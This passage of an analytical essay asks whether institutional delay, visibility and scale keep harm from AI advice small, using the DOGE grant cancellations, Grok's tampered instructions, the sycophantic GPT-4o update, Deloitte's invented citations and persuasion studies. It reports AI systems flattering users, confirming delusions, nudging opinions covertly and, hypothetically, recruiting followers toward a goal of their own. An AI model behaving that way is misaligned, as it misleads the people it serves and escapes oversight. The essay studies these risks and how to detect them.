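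One of the two, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT on grants that the agency's staff had not connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a plaintiff, Fox submitted 1,162 short grant descriptions. Each time he asked whether the project related "at all to DEI", without defining DEI, and requested a yes or no, explained in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses. Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for cancellation. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

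DOGE would probably have cancelled many of the grants without any help from AI. Besides ChatGPT, it used keyword searches and the staff's own ratings, and it treated the Biden administration's award of a grant as a reason to cancel it. It cancelled grants that nobody had marked as DEI and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. The case is better evidence about delay than about ChatGPT's influence, because the officials deliberately removed the delay.

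Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet" and complained that the work at the agency had dragged on for two or three weeks. On 31 March, Fox told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that pressure was coming from the top. Cavanaugh later said they had received no such pressure from the White House and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

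On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the explanation on the spreadsheet showed no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he could see that some were poor. In the same email he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Three weeks was enough time for McDonald to find errors, but he had no real power to stop the cancellations. A longer wait would have given the grant holders time to reach a judge, who did have that power.

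The cancellation letters claimed that "exceptional circumstances" prevented the agency from following its usual notification process. Such claims are a problem for any rule that requires delay, because most of these rules need an exception for emergencies, and the people in a hurry often decide what counts as one.

### Drafting rules faster

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, trucks and pipelines, planned to write regulations with AI. According to ProPublica, the department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a job that can take months or years.

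Using AI to draft a rule in an afternoon would shorten only part of the process. Under federal law, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, consider them, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Agencies can skip these steps for good cause, but a court may disagree that they had it. Because these requirements still apply, the plan leaves outsiders more protection than the holders of humanities grants had.

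AI drafting reduces the time people inside the department spend on each rule. An engineer who spends weeks writing a rule about brakes will discover problems while writing it, and nobody has that chance if the draft arrives complete. The public comment period could also become less useful without getting shorter. If the department proposed three times as many rules, the trucking firms and safety groups that read them would have a third of the time for each.

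Officials might then use AI to summarise the comments too. Farrell and Shalizi cite work by Daniel Berliner, who found that language models are good at identifying what many comments have in common but poor at picking out rare and unexpected ones. A summary could therefore miss a mechanic's comment about a flaw that nobody else has seen. The department would still wait for the period the law requires, but it would learn less from the comments it received.

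### Who gains from removing delay

Competition gives organisations a reason to cut these periods even when nobody objects to checking. A company that acts on AI advice in three weeks will often beat a rival that takes nine months, at least until its bad decisions come to light. If that takes years, the careful rival may already have lost its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pattern in legal services and scientific research, where they say competitors spend the time AI saves on an arms race with little benefit to society. They also observe that people constantly hear they will be left behind if they don't adopt AI.

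In government, the hope of better AI can have the same effect as a competitor. Farrell and Shalizi report that one of them asked somebody close to DOGE whether dismissing many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote that a chief executive's orders lose some fidelity at each level of management, and that AI agents would carry them out in unison. The friction argument would not apply to such agents.

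Farrell and Shalizi doubt that things will go so smoothly. Much of officials' work is balancing conflicting goals, such as creating jobs quickly and spending money well, and they argue that no software can find the single best answer to such questions. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

The usual reply to the worry about competition is that law and liability preserve some delay. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of medicine, where the state regulates devices and a doctor who left diagnosis to ChatGPT would risk a malpractice suit and professional censure. These restraints apply to every doctor, so a careful one is less likely to lose out to a reckless one.

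This reply is good where people expect to be held legally accountable, but weaker where they don't or where someone else will bear the consequences. The humanities agency had a legal process too, but it didn't slow the two officials down. McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated the Constitution, but the ruling came long after the letters went out and awarded no damages. A public comment period works better, because an agency that skips it risks having the rule struck down.

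### Slow repairs

Courts and agencies are also slow to undo bad decisions. A temporary order in July 2025 stopped the government from spending the grant money on something else, but the cancellations were still in effect when McMahon issued the final ruling on 7 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026). McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. On 17 June, the National Endowment for the Humanities explained in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) that it was reinstating the grants to comply with the court order. DOGE had sent most of the letters within 21 days of its first meeting, and grant holders then waited another 441 days for that notice.

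By then, some of the damage could not be undone. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, says her grant required her to take a year's leave from her job, starting on 1 May 2025. DOGE cancelled the grant on 3 April. In its *Award Reinstatement Instructions*, the National Endowment for the Humanities asks grant holders whether they still want the award and can still complete the project as planned.

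The same thing can happen in the county. If it needs nine months to introduce the new inspection schedule, it may need another nine to abolish it, and a flaw that nobody notices beforehand then does harm for longer than it would in a county that acts at once. Suppose that once the schedule is in force, somebody has a 5% chance each month of noticing the flaw, which takes 20 months on average. The result depends on how easy the flaw is to notice during the wait:

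| How the county acts | Average months in force, if the chance of noticing beforehand is 5% a month | The same, if it is 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Starts and reverses at once | 20 | 20 |
| Takes nine months to start and nine to reverse | 18 | 26 |
| Takes nine months to start, reverses at once | 13 | 18 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Being slow both to adopt a change and to drop it helps a little when the flaw is as easy to see on paper as in practice, but makes matters worse when the flaw is hard to see until the harm begins, as with the rust on the bridges. A county would do best to adopt a risky change slowly and drop it quickly, for example by letting its chief engineer restore the old inspections without waiting for a budget vote.

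## Whether bad decisions are seen and traced to the AI

A county can drop a bad inspection schedule only if somebody notices it is bad. Defenders of the friction argument expect somebody to notice, because important decisions happen in public. Councils publish their budgets, journalists read them, and residents complain when a bridge closes. On this view, an AI that keeps giving harmful advice will cause visible failures, and people will trace them to the AI and stop it.

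How well this works depends on observability, which is how far outsiders can see a decision, recognise it as wrong and trace it to the AI's text. Correction also has to come in time, so there are four conditions:

1. Outsiders can see the decision or its results.
2. They can recognise that it is wrong.
3. They can trace it to the AI's text.
4. Somebody can still reverse it.

In the bridge story, a resident saw a rusted support and knew that something was wrong, and the county could still bring back the old inspections. Tracing the error to the AI is harder. The photograph shows only rust, so the county might blame the weather or a contractor rather than a report from more than two years earlier. It could restore the inspections without learning where the idea to change them came from, but then nobody would warn other counties that had asked the same system about their bridges.

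Full correction requires all four conditions to hold, which weakens the friction argument. If each condition holds 80% of the time once the earlier ones do, all four hold only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41). By contrast, several mediocre checks can make a strong barrier against a harmful suggestion, because it has to get past all of them.

### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave it a photo from a dog show and got a reply on the same subject, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, in the technology newsletter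 Platformer, reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of them.

This case met all four conditions unusually well. The replies were public, anyone could see they had nothing to do with the question, Grok's name was on them, and xAI could change the instructions back. By then people had read the posts, but neither Newsday nor Platformer reports that anybody acted on them.

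Finding the cause took longer. Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee it did not name. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025) describes how outsiders had to guess until then. Some asked Grok, which might have been making up its answers. Golbeck worked out from the near-identical replies that somebody had written the response into the system, and thought this person had "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often" than intended.

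If Golbeck was right, people noticed the change because it was clumsy. Users would have had much less reason to suspect anything if Grok had made the same claims only when asked about South Africa.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It had blamed an employee for a similar change that February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In July, less than two months after the promise, Grok was in the news again, this time for the behaviour in the title of Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Outsiders can evidently get a company to fix one failure quickly without making the next one much less likely.

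### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt "slightly off". But the company's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. After monitoring usage and feedback for two days, the company concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous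 version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI withdrew the update five days after releasing it, whereas the humanities grant holders waited 441 days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody knows how many of them quit a job or sent an angry letter that weekend because the model had encouraged them, and restoring the old version did not help those who had already acted.

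OpenAI could see the problem because it could look at many conversations together. The individual decisions were much harder to see. Someone who resigns after a long chat with ChatGPT may have had good reasons to leave anyway, and their family may not know about the chat. A company can therefore correct a model quite quickly while nearly all the bad decisions the model encouraged remain uncorrected.

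### A consultant's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000). Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department put it online on 14 August, according to a department statement quoted by the news site Region.

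Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read in Deloitte's report that his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He concluded that the book was either invented by an AI or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge, and told the media. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that a journalist's questions reached the department by 22 August, eight days after the report was published and seven weeks after the date on it.

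The report was visible to someone with relevant expertise, who caught what Deloitte's own quality control had missed. Deloitte's chief executive later admitted, in an apology to the department (Deloitte, 2025), that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The discovery also involved some luck, because Rudge happened to know the supposed author's work and could see that the book was suspicious without understanding the IT system.

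Tracing the errors to an AI was harder than finding them. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used AI to summarise a court case and complete citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Six days later, the employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this. When Deloitte sent the corrected version on 26 September, its covering letter described a new passage disclosing only the AI use that the department had agreed to. The letter didn't mention AI in connection with the citations.

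The department posted the corrected version on 3 October, and Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee (A$97,587, about 22% of the total). According to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make more corrections, and has begun to act on the review's urgent points.

Deloitte maintains that none of the errors affected its findings or recommendations, which stayed the same. This may be true, but it would mean that the advice did not depend on the faulty references. Rudge told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. If the references played no part in the reasoning, removing them neither changes the quality of the advice nor shows whether it was good.

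One error in the journalist's list was harder to spot. Deloitte cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about system design, but according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone who only checked whether Carney had published in that issue of the journal would have found that he had, and might have looked no further.

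In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte faced similar accusations over invented research in a report it had written for a government in Canada. The problem may extend beyond Deloitte. Paoli notes that Britain's accounting regulator had warned in June that the four biggest accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits. A firm that doesn't monitor this will struggle to trace its mistakes to an AI.

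### Errors with nothing obvious to point at

Grok, GPT-4o and Deloitte are good evidence that public embarrassment can force a correction. They are poor evidence about how often bad advice gets corrected, because they became famous by being noticed. All three also involved something that a stranger could recognise as wrong without knowing what the right answer was. A lot of bad advice has no such feature:

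| Example | Can outsiders see it? | Can they tell that it is wrong? | Can they trace it to the AI? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement call: an AI recommends one of two qualified builders for a new bridge | Yes | Rarely, because nobody sees how the other builder would have done | Only if the official kept the answer | Not easily once work begins |
| An omission: a chatbot doesn't tell a widow about a benefit she could claim | No, because nothing happens | Yes, if anybody who knows the rules looks | Only if she kept the chat | Until the deadline for claims |
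| A slight lean: an AI recommends postponing repairs a little too often, across thousands of answers | Each decision, but not the pattern | Only by comparing many decisions | Only with records of who used the AI | In future answers, but not past ones |

In the judgement call, the individual decision may not be wrong. Both builders could do the job, and a careful official might have chosen either. But if the AI recommends the same builder whenever a choice is close, it gives that company an unfair advantage, and an auditor who examined the contracts one at a time would approve them all.

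The widow has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know that she missed the benefit. Her chatbot may have written nothing false, so a journalist may have no false sentence to quote. A friend who received the benefit might tell her about it. That is friction too, but it doesn't come from large decisions being public.

### When the AI's opinion feels like one's own

Bad decisions are harder still to trace to an AI if people don't realise that it has influenced them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that was set to suggest text favouring one side as they wrote. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the answers they gave in a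 survey afterwards.

AIhub (2023) reports that most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and that the researchers got a similar result with another topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant "doesn’t really feel like I’m being persuaded" because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

Naaman's team published a larger follow-up in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants in two experiments. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had help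 from the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes, like the one in ChatGPT, did not protect them.

In the overt conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested, people moved 0.49 points on a five-point scale, but they readily noticed the attempt to persuade them. The stealth version hardly moved them. Velez and colleagues conclude that just changing a chatbot's instructions may not easily make it both persuasive and undetected. The writing experiments suggest that this may be easier when someone is already writing about the topic, because the AI can then comment on it in every sentence without seeming to change the subject.

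The comparison is rough, since the topics and participants differed. The researchers also chose what people wrote about, so exposure was certain, and they measured opinions straight after the task. A person who calls a suggestion balanced may still have noticed its direction, because people tend to find opinions reasonable once they share them. Still, an official who drafts a proposal with such an assistant may sincerely defend the result as their own view. If the proposal turns out badly and an inquiry asks where the idea came from, that official will give an honest but wrong answer.

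Warnings work better on some tasks. In three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the first two, participants who were told how often the AI was wrong, or just that it could be wrong, made fewer errors and copied its bias less. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping, but it made them less likely to repeat the bias when they later worked alone. Perhaps warnings help more here because a classification has a right answer, so a suspicious person can check for mistakes. A warning helps less when people are deciding what they think about the death penalty.

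### How many people it takes to see a small shift

If nobody can recognise a lean in a single decision, it may still show up in a large number of them. Suppose researchers compare people who use an AI with similar people who don't, on some yes-or-no choice. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the share who would say yes without the AI, and d is the shift that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, which means that if the AI has no effect, there is a 5% chance that the study will report one in either direction. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that the study has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d if it exists. When p is close to one half, 2p(1 − p) is 0.5, and the formula becomes

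n = 7.84 × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d².

Researchers would need about 90 people in each group (3.92 / 0.21²) to detect the 21-point shift in a hypothetical vote that followed Velez and colleagues' overt conversation. They would need about 39,000 in each group (3.92 / 0.01²) to detect the 1-point shift from stealth persuasion.

The same formula applies to decisions. Suppose a county makes 500 close decisions a year with an AI's help, and a similar county makes 500 without it:

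| Shift in the share of yes decisions | Decisions needed from each county | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points | about 90 | 2 months |
| 10 points | about 390 | 9 months |
| 5 points | about 1,600 | 3 years |
| 1 point | about 39,000 | 78 years |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many observations. Velez and colleagues' final survey had 2,566 people and could reliably detect a shift in the vote only if it was about 3.8 points or more (2.8 times the standard error of 1.36 points). Their three-question attitude scale was more sensitive because it recorded how strongly people agreed, and it barely detected the stealth effect. Public records rarely contain such detail. They show that the committee voted to postpone the repair, but not how close its members came to voting the other way.

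Real observers have a harder task than the formula suggests, because it assumes that somebody has already picked the right question and found a fair comparison group. If nearly every county uses the same few AI systems, there may be no group without AI to compare them with. Observers could compare decisions before and after the counties adopted AI, but budgets, elections and the weather would have changed too, and any of these could easily shift decisions by a point.

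Visibility therefore restrains large, sudden influence far better than small, steady influence. Grok's change was obvious because its answers had been normal the day before. If an AI had made a county 1 point more willing each year for ten years to postpone repairs, there would have been no sudden change for anyone to notice.

### Comparing answers instead of people

Developers can look for bias in the AI's answers rather than in people's decisions. A company that logs the answers can compare a million of them, which no single reader could do, and researchers can collect large samples by sending the AI the same questions repeatedly.

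Comparing the AI's texts requires a much smaller sample than measuring changes in readers, because a text often changes far more than its readers do. The stealth assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose an ordinary version would have done so in 0.5% (an invented figure). A few hundred conversations from each version would probably be enough to detect the difference, whereas detecting the resulting 1-point shift among voters would take 39,000 people in each group.

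Velez and colleagues used a similar method to predict openings, rerunning people's earlier chats under the persuasive instruction. They also had another AI model judge whether each mention sounded natural or forced. A developer could do the same with every new version before release. Velez and colleagues point out that a company that tried to push its users to the left or right on many issues would be easier to catch than one promoting a single cause, because its answers would change on more topics.

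This reply substantially weakens the case for undetectable influence, but it works only if somebody measures the relevant behavior. OpenAI had extensive tests and real user data before it released the flattering GPT-4o, and it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the model more agreeable, and it then took testers' approval as a reason to launch.

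A developer that tests 1,000 topics at the 5% level can expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. A stricter test would avoid nearly all of them, but it needs about three times as many answers on each topic. Finding a 1-point change in how often the AI takes a particular side would then require about 120,000 answers per topic from each version. A large developer could probably manage this for the topics it cares about most, but a university research group might not be able to.

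Comparing versions also reveals only what has changed. If the old and new models both recommend postponing repairs too often, their answers will match and the developer will see nothing unusual. Finding this bias requires an outside standard, such as the judgement of experienced engineers, but on questions like the death penalty people don't agree on what a neutral answer would be. Similarly, a comparison will reveal that one model leaves out the widow's benefit only if another model mentions it.

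Outsiders also need enough access to check for bias themselves, because the developer may want it there. After the Grok episode, Golbeck warned that it is "awfully easy" for the people in charge of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth the systems give. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI promised to do, helps outsiders find bias that someone wrote into them, but it would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training.

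Even a complete log of answers doesn't show what people did with them. If a developer discovers that its model gave bad advice about bridges for six months, it can fix the model in a day, but it won't know which counties changed their inspections. The counties could work that out themselves only if their officials had kept the AI's answers with the proposals that relied on them. Australia's employment department had no such record for its welfare review. The department says it learned from a letter Deloitte had sent to someone else how AI had probably caused the review's errors.

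## Small effects across very many readers

Even if friction keeps the harm per reader small, a popular AI system has so many readers that the total can be large. The simplest version of the sum is

total effect = readers × exposure × shift, or T = N × e × s.

N is the number of people who use the system, e is the share of them who see the harmful text, and s is how much the text raises the chance that someone who sees it acts on it. Friction reduces e and s but not N.

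OpenAI reported in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that in one week 1% of them read bad advice about stopping a medicine, and that the advice makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to stop. Then 12 million people read it, and 120,000 stop who otherwise would not have. Both percentages are invented, and other guesses give very different totals:

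| Share of users who read the advice | Shift of 0.1 points | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1.2 million people) | 1,200 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% (12 million) | 12,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% (120 million) | 120,000 | 1.2 million | 6 million |

The largest total is 5,000 times the smallest, so people can choose one that supports either alarm or reassurance. The inputs are also easy to misuse. The 1-point shift from eight weeks of stealth persuasion may be zero, and it is already an average that includes people who never encountered the argument. Multiplying it by an exposure rate would adjust for those people twice.

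The example leaves out a good deal. After a reader decides to stop a medicine, a pharmacist or a worried daughter may step in. Without the chatbot, some of these people would have found worse advice on a website. Readers also talk to each other, which could spread the advice or stop it from spreading. The same system may also persuade many other people to take their medicine properly, so its net effect could be good, though that would not help those who stopped.

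Even a large number of affected people can be a tiny share of the population. In a hypothetical country with 10 million voters, 3 million use a chatbot and 300,000 ask it about the election. If its answers move 2% of them from one candidate to the other, 6,000 people switch and the gap between the candidates changes by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. That would change the result of only a very close election. But if the chatbot's answers lead 6,000 people to stop taking a medicine they need, each of them is at risk whatever everyone else does. The objection from scale is therefore stronger for harms to individuals than for decisions by majority.

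### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

People made many bad decisions long before chatbots existed. A common reply is that one system's error is worse than many people's errors because separate errors partly cancel out.

Suppose 10,000 officials each estimate the cost of repairing one bridge, and a national government adds up their estimates to set a budget. Each estimate is typically off by 10%, but some are too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one estimate divided by the square root of the number of estimates:

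σ / √n.

Now suppose all the officials use the same AI system, which makes every estimate 2% too low on top of the official's own error. The typical error of the average is then the square root of the lean squared plus the independent part squared:

√(b² + σ² / n).

Here σ is the typical error of one estimate (its standard deviation), n is the number of estimates and b is the shared lean. As n grows, the first formula shrinks towards zero and the second towards b:

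| Number of estimates | Typical error of the average, if independent | With a shared lean of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 25 | 2% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The shared tendency to underestimate hardly matters for a single bridge. But if the 10,000 repairs actually cost $1 billion in total, independent errors would make the budget wrong by about $1 million, while the shared underestimate would leave it about $20 million short.

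This is a good argument about budgets, prices and vote totals, because they are sums. It is much weaker for individual bridges, where independent errors also do harm, because inspecting one bridge too often doesn't help another that nobody inspects. If the AI also halved each official's own error to 5%, a typical estimate would be off by 5.4% instead of 10%, and most bridges would get better budgets even though the national total got worse. Someone who objects to a shared lean should say whether they are worried about the total or the individual bridges.

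The second formula also assumes the officials pass on the AI's lean in full. They might resist it, as people often resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on such resistance. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. In fact, an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more.

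Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI systems can't change their minds. People who see no point in arguing don't rehearse their own reasons, and so become more open to the other side's. The exercise question is a harmless topic, and people may defend their politics or budgets more stubbornly. Still, arguing back is a form of friction, and labelling a text as AI-written could reduce it.

### A tiny share of a very large number

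An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to act, or that one person in a hundred changed completely while the other 99 did not change. The total is the same, but in the second case a few people may do something drastic. With 1.2 billion users, a response that occurs in one person in 100,000 would occur in 12,000 people. An experiment with 3,000 participants would most likely include no one who responds that way.

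Records of real conversations can reveal cases this rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it.

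Another AI model rated each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion, for example, means that the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted:

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
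|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes cases with moderate potential, so its figure for actions can exceed the severe rate. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

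Claude usually reinforced what these users already believed or wanted to do, most often through flattery. For example, some users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and Claude confirmed it in capital letters. Anthropic's summary of the study describes people who then sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, none of which requires a colleague's approval.

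OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts people instead of conversations. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues give for ChatGPT, those would be about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together.

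These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because the users may have been ill already. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any product with so many users will have many who are distressed. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. Some might have been better off, but others might have had nobody to talk to, and ChatGPT may have given them a helpline number.

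Claude's users present the same difficulty. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may look for confirmation anywhere, and the conversation may be a symptom of the belief, its cause or both. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed.

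Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everybody else would flag 450 people correctly and about 500 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. In the Claude study, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale. Errors could also make the counts too low, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

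A developer could get much closer to an answer by giving a less flattering version to a random half of its users and following both groups over time. OpenAI reports that an update reduced unwanted responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. That figure measures what ChatGPT wrote, not how its readers were doing a month later.

### Only slightly better than people

An AI only slightly more persuasive than a talented person could take advantage of these numbers. Founders of cults and revolutionary parties attracted followers with ordinary human abilities, and an AI could hold far more conversations than any of them did. Campaign chatbots can already hold thousands in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A more persuasive AI could approach a great many people and concentrate on those who were interested. If one person in a million became devoted to it, 1.2 billion users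 would supply 1,200 followers. It might then have them act on its behalf, or help one ambitious politician win.

The average reader's resistance is a poor guide to the most willing reader's, as the argument says, but recruitment would be harder than it suggests. To find its 1,200 followers, the system would have to approach many people who would refuse, and some of them would post screenshots. The followers would be strangers scattered over the world, chosen for willingness rather than competence or access, and getting them to act together would involve all the friction that Elkus described. Successful revolutionaries also had wars or collapsing governments to help them. The argument also depends on the system pursuing a goal of its own across millions of separate chats. A system that merely agrees too readily with its users can harm many people, but it doesn't organize them.

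### The midterms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. One might expect to see such effects by now if AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had caused a late swing that the polls partly missed, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

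Some campaigns also had chatbots exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the experiments. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700, of whom 170 to 340 would stay engaged for an hour or more.

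The hour is a strange standard, because participants in the petition experiments talked for about seven minutes. But the 1.7% reply rate is hard to dispute. Even if all 1,700 people who replied moved as far as those in the overt conversation about basic income, where 21% more would have voted the other way, the campaign would gain fewer than 400 votes from 100,000 voters. It would probably gain many fewer, because people hold firmer views about parties than about basic income. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the business expect AI to revolutionise political texting, while others think texts are an annoying tool that AI won't improve.

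Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, explains the weak results in much the same way. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A million dollars would therefore persuade between about 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

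Tadepalli's evidence from the advertisements is weaker than his evidence from the chatbots. Viewers often skip advertisements and can't question them, even when AI generated them, so the failure of these advertisements is weak evidence about conversations with chatbots. Parties also don't spend at random. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, or spent heavily because they expected to lose.

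### Propaganda with and without an audience

Foreign governments have tried harder than most to persuade people covertly, and OpenAI has published reports on such campaigns since 2024. It rates each campaign's impact on the Breakout Scale, from 1 (least) to 6 (most). None of the five campaigns in the first report scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes, and several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audience.

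Later cases mostly follow this pattern. One campaign's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and OpenAI found that none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese effort to stir up opposition to American data centres and reports finding no evidence of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

The ratings jumped in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America, which scored 5, and an Iranian campaign aimed at readers of English, which scored 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had considered high-impact.

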